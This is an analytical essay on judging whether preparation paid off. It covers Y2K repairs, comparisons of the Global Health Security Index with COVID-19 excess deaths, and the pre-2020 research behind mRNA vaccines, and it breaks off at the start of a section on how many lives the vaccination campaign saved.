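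Fixing on failure also requires someone to notice the failure. From January 2000, PathLAN, a program used by nine British hospitals, miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth. As Thomas recounts, more than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and women who belonged in the high-risk group were told that they needed no further tests. The program did not crash, and the error came to light because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. By then a repair could protect future patients, but it could not restore the choice those women would have had. This is a serious objection to fixing on failure, and it applies to any system that can keep producing plausible wrong answers.

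Some of the trouble came from the repairs. A botched fix at the Pentagon stopped the processing of satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and little data came through for several days after that. An Australian utility installed replacement systems that left it unable to issue accurate bills. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. (Thomas was an expert witness in the court case.) An evaluator has to subtract this damage from whatever harm the repairs prevented. The simplest estimate of the probability of necessity assumes that preparation never causes harm, and an evaluator can't assume that here.

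### Failures that went unreported

On a conference call on 4 January 2000, the national coordinators heard of two outages, with reports in from 142 countries, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000). A month later, the International Y2K Cooperation Center listed more than 50 kinds of fault. By the end of February, the list kept by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem ran to several pages and included faults in countries that had officially reported none. In Britain, surveys found that about 5% of private firms had experienced computer failures. Prison doors failed in British Columbia, Canada. Neither the Center's list nor the committee's includes the screening errors.

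The number of reported faults depended heavily on how thoroughly each country looked for them. Sweden reported 87 faults by mid-January and Japan 47, and the Center described both countries' reporting systems as unusually thorough. Sweden had also spent more for its size than any other country the Center compared. Comparing reported failures with spending could therefore wrongly suggest that the repairs had caused the failures.

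The lists can also overcount. The Senate committee could not verify each incident or confirm that Y2K had caused it. Thomas counts 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The committee's list instead has minor faults at American and Spanish plants, several small ones in Japan and a 45% cut in output at a plant in Ukraine. Thomas took his figure from a news story that had since disappeared from the web, so it is safer not to rely on it.

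A lack of public reports doesn't show how many minor faults occurred. Quiggin quotes the President's Council as saying that, in surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K glitches, almost none of which the public knew about. The bug was therefore common, and companies could usually deal with it quietly. No government could have hidden a city without power or the collapse of a large bank, so better reporting would change our estimate of small failures much more than our estimate of large ones.

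### Italy and the late starters

People often cite Italy as the country that did nothing and was fine. (Quiggin is more careful, and says only that its efforts were limited.) The International Y2K Cooperation Center took IDC's estimates of spending in 1999 and divided them by the number of telephone lines, as a rough guide to how many digital systems each country had. Thomas reproduces three of the results:

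| | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, so the claim that it did nothing is false. But these figures cover only one year, and American organisations had been working on the problem since the mid-1990s. IDC estimated that the whole American effort cost $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If the Italians did almost all of their work in 1999, Americans outspent them by about eight to one per line. Italy's known failures were still modest. Court computers in Naples and Venice mixed up dates, a court in Bari erased its 1999 data, and 20 small towns had various problems. Italy probably did much less than the United States and came through about as well.

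Few experts expected this. Shortly before January 1, 2000, Computerworld quoted Kazim Isfahani, an analyst at Giga Information Group, as calling it "ridiculous" to think that countries such as Italy and Spain could suddenly be ready when American firms had needed five or six years.

Part of the explanation may be that late starters benefited from work others had already done. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) reported that repairing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998. Automated tools instead brought it down to a few cents. Once a supplier had written a patch, customers everywhere could install it. Late starters also knew which systems they could ignore. By mid-1999 American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency had published a brochure listing the systems at risk in a chemical plant,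 so a plant manager in another country did not need to repeat the search.

An invented example shows what this does to a comparison. Two countries are the same size. The early starter spends $40 billion on repairs and suffers $5 billion of damage. The late starter spends $5 billion, using the early starter's tools and patches, and suffers $10 billion. It looks as if the early starter paid an extra $35 billion to avoid $5 billion of damage. Whether that is right depends on what would have happened if the early starter had done nothing:

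| | If the danger was serious | If the danger was small |
|---|---|---|
| Early starter's damage without its programme | $100bn | $15bn |
| Late starter's damage without the early starter's tools | $70bn | $10bn |
| Damage the early programme prevented at home | $95bn | $10bn |
| Damage it prevented abroad | $60bn | $0 |
| Total prevented, for $40bn | $155bn | $10bn |

In both cases an observer sees the same spending and the same damage in January 2000. We therefore can't tell from comparing the countries whether the early programme was worth the money. We have to find out whether the late starters relied on the early ones' work. For mainframe software they probably did, given how far the price fell. The argument is weaker for embedded chips, where the early starters mainly found that there was little to repair.

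This explanation is weakest for the countries that spent almost nothing. The Center's spending figures range from $318 per line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and even a free patch takes someone's time to install. Koskinen said poorer countries had less trouble because they ran much of their power and telephone equipment on analogue controls. Quiggin thinks countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because the old programs were the ones with two-digit years. Each could be right about different systems. Eastern Europe is better evidence for Quiggin than Italy is, though nobody seems to have counted how many vulnerable systems Eastern Europe had.

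A single country such as Australia might well have saved money by waiting for others to do the work. Not every country could have waited, since someone had to write the tools and find out that lifts were safe. Koskinen believed that if everyone had waited until early 1999, the big banks would never have finished.

### A survey published before the date

Most verdicts on Y2K came afterwards, from people who knew what had happened. Ross Anderson, who sat on Cambridge University's Y2K committee, published his in *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999) on 11 December, three weeks before the date change. The university had some 7,000 staff in more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, whose work included treating patients, running particle accelerators, and housing and feeding students. Each body was asked to list its systems, mark the critical ones, and test them or ask the supplier about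 them.

Most of the university's devices were fine. Many PCs only needed someone to reset the date by hand. Some equipment would print a wrong date that nobody used, such as a heart monitor whose tapes doctors read straight away. Suppliers had sent patches for all the expensive equipment that needed them. The university had to replace only a few devices, including laboratory radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms.

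Anderson then asked what would have happened if nobody had noticed these last faults until New Year, and found a workaround for each. If an electronic door failed, for instance, someone could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He concluded that if the university had done nothing about Y2K, "we would not have been much worse off". The departments' reports probably overstated the problem, since one asked for a new microwave oven and some asked to replace computers that others planned to reset by hand.

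Anderson's work is a good model for gathering evidence in advance. He counted the harmless systems as well as the faulty ones, considered what each serious fault would have done if ignored, and published while events could still prove him wrong. He was also revising his own earlier warnings. In 1996 the possibility of chaos had helped persuade him to buy a secluded country house with a well, although he had seen London firms survive bombs that destroyed their computers.

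At a seminar in July 1998, he had given a 5% chance of serious national disruption, 15% of lesser disruption such as local utility failures, 60% of indirect harm from business failures overseas, and 20% of no measurable damage to the economy. The last of these is closest to what happened. Splitting the chances equally among the four outcomes would have given it 25%, so this early forecast was slightly worse than guessing. By December 1999, after the survey, he expected that many things might break but few would matter. This was much closer to what happened, but he gave no new probabilities, so we can't score the improvement.

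The survey is limited as evidence about Y2K as a whole. Anderson's "nothing" meant that Cambridge did nothing while its suppliers kept writing patches, so he was measuring what the university's own effort added to everyone else's. A university can also fall back on paper more easily than a bank can, and Anderson's laboratory wrote only 200 to 300 cheques a month. He acknowledged this, and still thought that a big company or a bank might collapse.

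Anderson was more confident about small firms, and thought the average owner was quite rational in doing "absolutely nothing". It is hard to know how many did nothing. Action 2000, the company the UK Government had set up to promote Y2K work, rated 86% of small and medium-sized firms "on course/complete" in October 1999, but it was grading the results of its own campaign. Anderson had not surveyed small firms, so his view is not a reliable guide either. This uncertainty also weakens Quiggin's use of small businesses as a comparison group, at least in Britain.

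### Some repairs were vital, but was the last billion?

Suppose a country spends $100 billion on repairs. The first $20 billion goes to banks and benefit systems and prevents $200 billion of harm. The next $30 billion prevents $40 billion of harm, and the last $50 billion prevents $5 billion. The whole programme prevents $245 billion of harm, more than twice its cost, but the last $50 billion is largely wasted. Defenders and critics of Y2K spending can both be right, because defenders usually argue about the total and critics about the last part (the marginal spending).

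Large financial and administrative systems are the strongest candidates for the first group. Their programs depended on dates, tests found faults in a large share of those programs, and staff could not have done the work by hand. Repairs also took too long to leave until something broke. Anderson had worked at a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years in 1986. His manager worked out that the software would begin to fail 180 days before the millennium, starting with six-month deposits, and the bank eventually had to spend a great deal of money on repairs.

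Koskinen's claim that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January if work had stopped two years earlier is untested but believable. Britain's tax authority, the Inland Revenue, spent £30 million on repairs, and the UK Government thought a failure might have cost up to ten times as much. By a rough calculation using the upper figure, the repairs were worth the money if the chance of failure without them was above 10%, which is a low threshold for software of this kind.

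Medical software and equipment were also worth repairing where a wrong date could produce a wrong result, because the error might go unnoticed. But much of the checking was duplicated. Anderson complained that Britain's hundreds of hospitals all had to write to the same manufacturers and got the same evasive replies, after the government's Medical Devices Agency had declined to run a shared database. The danger was real, but money was wasted, and one central testing programme would presumably have cost much less.

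Most checks of other embedded chips found no problems. Some checking was necessary to learn this, but far fewer people needed to repeat it than did. For ordinary office computers, fixing problems as they appeared would usually have been enough.

Nobody has shown where in this range the last billion dollars went. Koskinen said he knew of no bank or telephone company that thought it could have done as well on half the money. Managers were unlikely to tell him otherwise, because they had more to fear from a failure than from overspending. Quiggin adds that companies in the United States also risked being sued over any failure they had not tried to prevent.

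Comparing countries that all prepared seriously might show at what point extra spending stopped helping. The Dutch central government spent the equivalent of £570 million and the British £380 million, although the Netherlands is much smaller, and both countries had little disruption at New Year. But their accounts may not cover the same work. To support Quiggin's claim that *most* of the money was wasted, someone would need to know what each group of repairs cost and what would have failed without it. Many organisations had that information in their inventories and test results in 1999, but they refused to share it, as Anderson complained at the time.

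## Comparing the prepared with the unprepared: national scores and COVID-19 deaths

COVID-19 allows a more informative comparison of prepared and unprepared countries than 1 January 2000, when too little went wrong for the comparison to show much. The pandemic killed millions of people across nearly every country, and researchers had published readiness scores for almost all of them just before it began. The first comparisons suggested that countries with higher scores had done worse. Several later ones found the opposite after correcting for uncounted deaths and differences in population age, but researchers still disagree about whether the scores measure anything that saved lives.

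### The index and the early results

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index is a project of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. It first appeared in late 2019 and scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. According to the GHS Index website, the 2021 edition has 171 questions grouped into 37 indicators and six categories. The categories are prevention, detection, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and infrastructure.

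The scorers work from public documents, so they can miss a capability that a government never wrote about or give credit for a plan that nobody could carry out. NTI (2021) uses neutral weights and lets users substitute their own, so the overall score doesn't reflect any estimate of which capabilities save the most lives. At best, a high score shows that a country had a capability, not that anyone used it or that using it helped.

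The United States had the highest score on the Global Health Security Index and a very high COVID-19 death toll. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) found that scores did not predict pandemic responses among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries (*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*). Other researchers found that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

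The comparison depends partly on when deaths are counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with COVID-19 deaths per head in the larger European Union countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic the correlation was 0.52, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have more deaths. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so higher-scoring countries now tended to have fewer deaths. Early deaths depended heavily on where the virus arrived first, and well-connected countries were more exposed. By mid-2021 vaccines had also begun to affect death rates. An evaluator who can choose the end date after seeing the figures could argue either that higher scores went with fewer deaths or that they did not.

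### Deaths that nobody counted

A country with few laboratories will miss many COVID-19 deaths, and it will also score badly on the index. Poor preparation can therefore make a country's death toll look lower than it was. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported deaths with estimates of the true number from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%.

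They then corrected the death figures one step at a time. The table gives their results for the first 300 days of each country's epidemic, before most people could get a vaccine. All three rows already allow for national income.

| Measure of deaths | Difference in death rate for a 10% higher score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 9% higher | 2% lower to 22% higher |
| Corrected for under-counting | 1% lower | 11% lower to 10% higher |
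| Corrected for under-counting and age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

Correcting the count removes the apparent harm from preparation, but a benefit appears only after the correction for age.

Excess mortality is another way to find uncounted deaths. Statisticians project how many people would have died in a normal year and subtract that from the number who died. If the trend from 2015 to 2019 points to 100,000 deaths in 2020 and 118,000 people die, the excess is 18,000, or 18%. This includes people who died of COVID-19 without a diagnosis and people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. Any deaths that the lockdowns prevented, for example from influenza, lower the excess.

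Measuring excess deaths directly requires good death records, which many countries in Africa and Asia don't have. Modellers estimate excess deaths in those countries from other facts about them.

### Allowing for age

COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and rich countries have older populations. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* that age explained 47% of the variation between countries in the share of infected people who died (uncertainty interval 18% to 68%).

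Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, allowed for this with a comparative mortality ratio (CMR). For each country *c*, they calculated

$$CMR_c=\frac{\text{excess deaths}_c}{\sum_i u_i\,p_{c,i}}$$

where *uᵢ* is the COVID-19 death rate of Americans in age group *i*, and *p*<sub>*c,i*</sub> is the number of people in country *c* in that age group. The denominator is the number of deaths the country would have had if its people had died at American rates for their age.

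Suppose the American rates are 1 death per 1,000 people under 65 and 15 per 1,000 people over 65. Two countries each have 20 million people and 51,000 excess deaths, so their crude death rates are equal. One has 1 million people over 65, which gives 34,000 expected deaths at American rates and a ratio of excess to expected deaths of 1.5. The other has 4 million, which gives 76,000 expected deaths and a ratio of about 0.67. After adjusting for age, the younger country's death rate is more than twice the older country's.

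Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and the excess death rate was 0.11 before adjusting for age structure, too weak to distinguish from zero. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths than their age structure would predict. The score still accounted for only about 15% of the variation (the square of 0.39). The United States had the top score but came 41st out of 57 high-income countries.

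One weakness of the adjustment is that it relies on American death rates, although deaths seem to have risen less steeply with age in poorer countries than in rich ones. If younger adults in poorer countries were more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to preparation, such as untreated illness, using American rates would underestimate expected deaths in low-scoring countries with young populations and make preparation look more useful than it was. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical ratios with 21 other reference countries, but all of those were in Europe, North America or north-east Asia.

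### Income and other doubts

Income is an obvious confounder, since richer countries can also afford oxygen, sick leave and early vaccines. When Ledesma and colleagues added income per head to their regression, the mortality ratio was 0.21 lower for every five additional index points (95% interval 0.06 to 0.37), compared with 0.29 lower without it. So income explained roughly a quarter of the association. The population-weighted average ratio was 1.79, so if the remaining association were entirely causal, five more points would have reduced excess deaths in a typical country by about 12%.

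However, the result depends on the source of the death estimates. The 0.21 comes from IHME's figures, and the association disappeared with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. In countries that scored below 40, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too much on reported deaths, which are least complete in those countries. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that IHME's figures are right. All three groups fill the gaps with models, and if a model predicts high mortality wherever health systems are weak, some of the correlation with a preparedness score comes from the model itself.

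Three of the eight authors worked for NTI, which helps produce the index, although they declared no competing interests. They did publish the unfavourable results from the other two sets of estimates.

Ledesma and colleagues' main analysis used the 2021 scores, which were compiled during the pandemic. A government that coped well in 2020 may have improved its plans while doing so, so its higher score could be a result of its success rather than a cause. GHS Index (2022) reports that countries did build capacity "on the fly". Ledesma and colleagues got almost the same answer when they reran the analysis with the 2019 edition, which makes this explanation less likely. Anyone repeating the check should use the 2019 scores as NTI first published them, because NTI later re-scored that edition to match questions it had revised after COVID-19 began.

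Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME's estimates, for 177 countries, and found no meaningful association between the index and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Part of the disagreement may come from their method. They removed the variation associated with income and other background factors, then checked whether the index could explain what was left. Since rich countries also tend to be the prepared ones, this procedure attributes to income some of any benefit that came from preparation. Ledesma and colleagues avoided this bias by estimating the two effects together. But Bollyky and colleagues accounted for more background factors, including obesity, smoking and air pollution, so neither analysis is clearly better.

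### Comparing like with like

Another way to deal with confounding is stratification, which means dividing countries into similar groups and looking for the association within each one. This invented example shows why it can matter:

| Country | Economy | Index score | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emerging | 40 | 20% |
| B | Emerging | 45 | 17% |
| C | Emerging | 50 | 20% |
| D | Advanced | 55 | 8% |
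| E | Advanced | 60 | 11% |
| F | Advanced | 65 | 8% |

The correlation across all six countries is −0.85, but it comes entirely from the difference between advanced and emerging economies. Within each group the correlation is zero. A straight line fitted to all six countries implies that raising a country's score by ten points would cut excess deaths by about five percentage points. But ten more points would only bring country A up to the score of country C, which had just as many excess deaths as country A.

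Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found something similar in real data. They used only 59 countries, all with complete monthly death records, so they avoided the modelled estimates on which IHME and WHO disagree. Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers analysed advanced economies (average score 58) and emerging economies (average score 47) separately, the association weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the index works better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

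This seriously weakens the case for reading the worldwide correlation as the effect of preparation. But splitting 59 countries in two leaves small groups with a narrower range of scores, so a modest real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The sample also contains few poor countries, where basic preparation might matter most.

In contrast, the 2024 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues divided countries into four income groups and found that, in every group, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer age-adjusted deaths before vaccines were widespread. A 10% higher score was associated with a death rate 9% to 22% lower, depending on the group. None of the four results is statistically significant alone. If we average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, the difference is about 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 19%. So the association can persist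 among countries with similar incomes. But the analysis again relies on IHME's estimates, and the Jang team's better records cover too few countries to settle the question.

Geography can hide a benefit of preparation as well as create a false one. Many small islands score poorly on the index, but islands had much lower excess mortality on average, probably because they could close their borders before the virus spread. Including them with other countries therefore makes low scores look safer than they were. When researchers separated 49 islands from 145 other countries and territories, higher scores were associated with clearly lower age-adjusted excess mortality among the 145, even after adjusting for income, but not among the islands. Being able to keep a virus out did not raise a country's score, and one indicator gave higher scores to countries that had not restricted trade and travel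 because of disease.

### Which parts held up

In the 2023 analysis by Ledesma and colleagues, risk environment was the category most closely associated with lower mortality. Its correlation with the mortality ratio was −0.59, and it was the only category still associated with lower mortality when they switched to the WHO and *Economist* estimates. Within this category, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60.

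It is doubtful whether government effectiveness counts as preparation, because a health ministry cannot create it with a pandemic budget. An effective government will probably write better emergency plans and also make better decisions in an emergency, whether or not it follows the plans. Government effectiveness is therefore a confounding factor, but the index includes it in the score. A fairer test of preparation would remove it from the score and adjust for it separately.

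Jang and colleagues came close to doing this for 2021 by putting all six categories and the type of economy into one regression. Early detection was still associated with lower excess mortality, as was the risk environment, while the other four categories added little. Early detection covers surveillance and laboratories, which are preparation in the ordinary sense, so this is some of the better evidence that preparation helped. The evidence is still thin, because the categories overlap and their effects are hard to separate with only 59 countries.

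The association was weaker for emergency plans. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with them had slightly lower mortality after adjusting for income, but the result was only borderline significant. Neither exercising the plans nor the health system category as a whole was clearly associated with mortality. These results may reflect the scoring more than the effects of exercises or hospitals. A country gets credit for holding an exercise, but the records can't show whether anyone fixed the problems it revealed.

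Trust is another possible explanation. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted their government and, especially, one another. They calculated that if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, there might have been 40% fewer infections, provided the association was causal. They found no association for government effectiveness, which Ledesma and colleagues had found so important. The index's own researchers also reported that social cohesion, polarisation and perceived corruption influenced excess mortality.

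Governments can build some trust in advance by telling people the truth about risks and working with local leaders, so trust is partly a matter of preparation. But low trust between people is associated with inequality and corruption, which take decades to change. Some of the trust surveys also ran as late as 2021, when how well a country had handled the pandemic could already have changed the answers.

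These doubts matter for current spending. GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026) puts Africa's average score at 41.5, up from 32.4 in 2021. NTI's *New Africa Health Security Index reveals how rising threats and health emergencies* describes the continent as nearly 30% more prepared and says that investments have "paid off". On Ledesma and colleagues' main estimate, a nine-point gain would lower the mortality ratio by about 0.4, a large benefit for a region like sub-Saharan Africa, where the ratio averaged 2.85. If we use WHO's death estimates instead, we would expect no benefit.

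### Stronger designs

All of these analyses compare countries that differ in many ways. A difference-in-differences design instead takes the change in the prepared group and subtracts the change in the unprepared group over the same period. The subtraction cancels any permanent difference between the groups, such as one always having had better hospitals.

Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025) studied 191 countries in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*. They distrusted the figures for COVID-19 deaths, so they used childhood vaccination to judge whether health services kept running.

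| | Average coverage, 2015–2019 | Coverage in 2021 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 countries scoring 57 or more | 92.9% | 92.2% | −0.7 |
| 169 countries scoring below 57 | 86.3% | 82.2% | −4.1 |
| Difference in differences | | | 3.4 |

Adjusting for income group and region reduced the benefit in 2021 from 3.4 points to 1.2, with a 95% interval from just above zero to 2.4. It averaged 0.9 points from 2020 to 2022.

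The design works only if coverage in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the extra preparation. Headley and colleagues found that coverage in the two groups had moved roughly in parallel before 2020, which is reassuring but can't show that the pandemic would have affected them equally. Nineteen of the 22 high scorers were high-income countries and none was in Africa.

They also chose the cut-off of 57 by trying every whole number and taking the lowest at which a benefit appeared. This search makes a chance result more likely, and the published intervals don't seem to allow for it. Their largest reported effect is for an indicator called "environmental risks", which covers urbanisation, deforestation and natural disasters. That suggests the method was still picking up differences between kinds of country.

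Excess mortality already measures change from a country's own past, so comparing it between prepared and unprepared countries is roughly a difference-in-differences calculation. This removes differences in ordinary death rates but not in how hard the virus would have hit each country even without preparation, so differences in age, wealth and geography can still badly distort the comparison.

A synthetic control is useful when only one place prepared. Suppose a province built an outbreak surveillance network in 2015. The evaluator looks for a weighted average of other provinces, perhaps 60% of one and 40% of another, that closely matched the province's death rate over the ten years before 2015. If the province then has a lower death rate than the weighted average in 2020, the network may be the reason. The comparison is more convincing if the earlier years include epidemics, because two places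 can have similar death rates in ordinary years even if a new virus would spread much faster in one than in the other.

Funders can sometimes assign preparation at random. If 80 districts qualify for a preparedness grant and there is money for 40, the funder can choose the 40 by lot. If the funder ranks the applications instead, an evaluator can compare districts just above the cut-off with those just below it, which are probably similar in other ways. Infections spread between neighbouring districts, so it would be better to draw lots among clusters of districts that are some distance apart.

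The comparison may also include too few places to detect an effect. Suppose preparation reduces excess mortality by three percentage points, and excess mortality varies between places with a standard deviation of ten points. An evaluator would need about 175 prepared places and 175 unprepared ones for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The index covers only 195 countries. Even if half of them had been randomly assigned to prepare, the chance of detecting the effect would have been about 55%.

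## Following one investment into the crisis: research and biosecurity before COVID-19

Comparing countries can't show whether anyone used a particular piece of preparation. An evaluator can sometimes learn more by following one investment from the original grant to its use in the crisis, a form of process tracing. The research behind the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 is the best documented case. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the recipient's cells follow to make a harmless piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to attack. American regulators authorised two of them, from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna, in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but most of the science behind them was much older.

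### Four inventions and their substitutes

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, trace the vaccines to four inventions.

The work on the spike protein began with research on respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), after a vaccine against it failed in 1966. Decades later, researchers worked out that a viral protein is a better target for the immune system in the shape it has before the virus fuses with a cell ("prefusion") than in the shape it takes afterwards. Barney Graham of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and his collaborators applied this to coronaviruses, which had caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the MERS outbreak of 2012. They had the prefusion structure of a human coronavirus by 2016, and soon afterwards found two small changes that hold the MERS spike in that shape. The same changes worked on the COVID-19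 virus, whose spike they had characterised within weeks of the start of the pandemic.

The mRNA itself provoked strong inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed that chemically modified mRNA could avoid this, and in 2008 they showed that one such modification also made the mRNA more stable and led cells to make more protein from it. The vaccines carry mRNA into cells in tiny fatty shells called lipid nanoparticles, which Pieter Cullis's group in Vancouver developed with Canadian public money. The last invention was the know-how to turn these parts into a vaccine for people. The first human trial, of a rabies vaccine from the German company CureVac, began in 2013 with money from the US Department of Defense.

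| Invention | Use in 2020 | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Prefusion spike | The target for both vaccines | The natural spike, which the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine used |
| Modified mRNA | Less inflammation, more protein | Unmodified mRNA, which CureVac used |
| Lipid nanoparticles | Carried the mRNA into cells | Probably nothing that was ready for mass use |
| Experience of making and testing mRNA vaccines | Let both companies start at once | Gaining the experience during 2020, which would have taken time |

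CureVac's COVID-19 vaccine was about 48% effective in its main trial, while the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines were about 95% effective in theirs. This comparison is close to a test of modified mRNA, because CureVac used unmodified mRNA with a similar spike protein and lipid shell. But CureVac's vaccine was also given at a lower dose and tested against newer variants, so the modification may explain only part of the difference.

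Other kinds of vaccine could also have replaced mRNA vaccines altogether. By March 2021, 93 COVID-19 vaccines were in clinical trials, 25 of them in the final phase, according to *Lipid-Based Nanoparticles in the Clinic and Clinical Trials*. Britain authorised the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which uses a harmless virus instead of a lipid shell, four weeks after Pfizer-BioNTech's. Without any mRNA research, vaccination in rich countries would therefore probably have begun only weeks later, though with fewer and less effective doses.

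The substitute, Oxford's vaccine, was also a product of preparation. Oxford had already been developing a MERS vaccine on the same platform, with support from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), founded in 2017 to speed up vaccines against diseases likely to cause epidemics. Oxford's vaccine belongs in the counterfactual if we are asking only what mRNA research added. To work out what all the earlier research on coronavirus vaccines added, we also have to remove Oxford's head start, which makes the delay longer.

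Patents and licences are strong evidence that companies used the earlier work. Pfizer-BioNTech's executives have said that the company took no US government support to develop its vaccine, but Lalani and colleagues reply that it could not have made one without licensed technologies from US taxpayer-funded research. The licences can't rule out that someone else would have made the same inventions by 2020, and governments in Canada and Germany were paying for related work.

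Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a single Japanese company that did not produce an mRNA vaccine quickly. He concluded that the two successful firms had benefited from years of research and trials on other diseases. That fits the rest of the evidence, but the two firms also had government help during the pandemic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their earlier work from the effect of that help.

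### Working backwards from a success

Lalani and colleagues also added up US government spending on the vaccines. They started from 121 patents, identified 205 researchers and found 2,676 NIH grants linked to the researchers' papers. They counted 34 of these grants as directly related to the vaccines. Together with contracts from other agencies, those 34 grants came to $337 million between 1985 and 2019, and $31.6 billion from January 2020 to March 2022.

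The largest item in the earlier sum was $148 million that the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a federal agency, awarded to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine. An evaluator who looked only for coronavirus spending would have missed it.

The earlier money was about 1% of the total. That share is no guide to how much it contributed, because $29.2 billion of the later money went on buying doses. The $337 million is also a cautious figure. It leaves out 603 grants worth $5.9 billion that Lalani and colleagues classed as indirectly related without reading the abstracts, as well as all private and foreign money, including CEPI's. Another study they cite put the NIH's spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million. (Their account of the later money is inconsistent in one place. Moderna received $10.8 billion according to their results, but more than $18 billion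 according to their discussion.)

A bigger problem is that they started with vaccines that worked and looked for the grants behind them. Nobody in 2005 could have picked out those 34 grants, so the cost of having that research ready includes many projects that failed. According to the study that gave the $943 million figure, the NIH spent $17.2 billion on vaccine technologies of all kinds before 2020. That is closer to the cost of being prepared than $337 million is, although much of the research had other uses.

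### From days to deaths

If earlier research brought vaccination forward, the next step is to estimate how many lives that saved per day gained. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) modelled a related scenario, in which the world met CEPI's goal of being able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. COVID-19 vaccination would then have started on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did.

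The researchers fitted a model of the epidemic to estimated excess deaths in 180 countries, leaving out China. They used it to estimate how easily the virus was spreading in each country over time, apart from the effect of immunity. They then reran the model to the end of 2021 with earlier vaccination. The table gives the deaths averted, in millions, beyond those the real campaign prevented.

| What happens to restrictions | Vaccines 232 days earlier | Also more manufacturing and stronger health systems |
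|---|---|---|
| Same as in reality | 8.33 | 11.01 |
| Lifted earlier but gradually, schools first | 7.12 | 10.30 |
| Lifted within two months of reaching a vaccination target | 5.76 | 9.20 |

CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* quotes the figure of 8.3 million, which assumes that governments would have kept restrictions equally long with or without a vaccine. That seems unlikely. If they had lifted restrictions quickly, fewer people would have been saved, but each country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions on average. The published uncertainty interval for the 8.33 million estimate is 7.70 to 8.68 million, but it covers only the model's parameters. Assuming that governments lifted restrictions quickly moves the estimate well outside that interval.

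The "vaccines 232 days earlier" column also depends on more than faster research. It moves each country's whole rollout forward unchanged, so factories would have had to supply as many doses in spring 2020 as they did the following winter. In *mathematical modelling of the 100 day target*, Bilgin, Munira and colleagues studied future pandemics in Indonesia and found that public uptake and steady delivery were key factors alongside early availability.

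The number of deaths averted also depends on timing. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of the 8.33 million deaths averted, and high-income countries for 1.33 million, because many poorer countries had vaccinated few people when the deadly delta variant reached them in 2021. In the model, variants emerge when they did historically, but Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that earlier vaccination might have slowed or hastened the evolution of new ones.

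Dividing 8.33 million by 232 gives about 36,000 lives for each day gained. This is only an average, and it measures the benefit of vaccines arriving earlier than they did. To estimate how much research done before 2020 helped, an evaluator would need to model the opposite case, with vaccines arriving weeks or months later than December 2020, like the delayed campaigns in the Los Angeles mpox model.

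### Nearly 20 million lives or about one million

The research behind the actual vaccination campaign could not have saved more lives than the campaign did, but estimates of how many the campaign saved differ more than tenfold.

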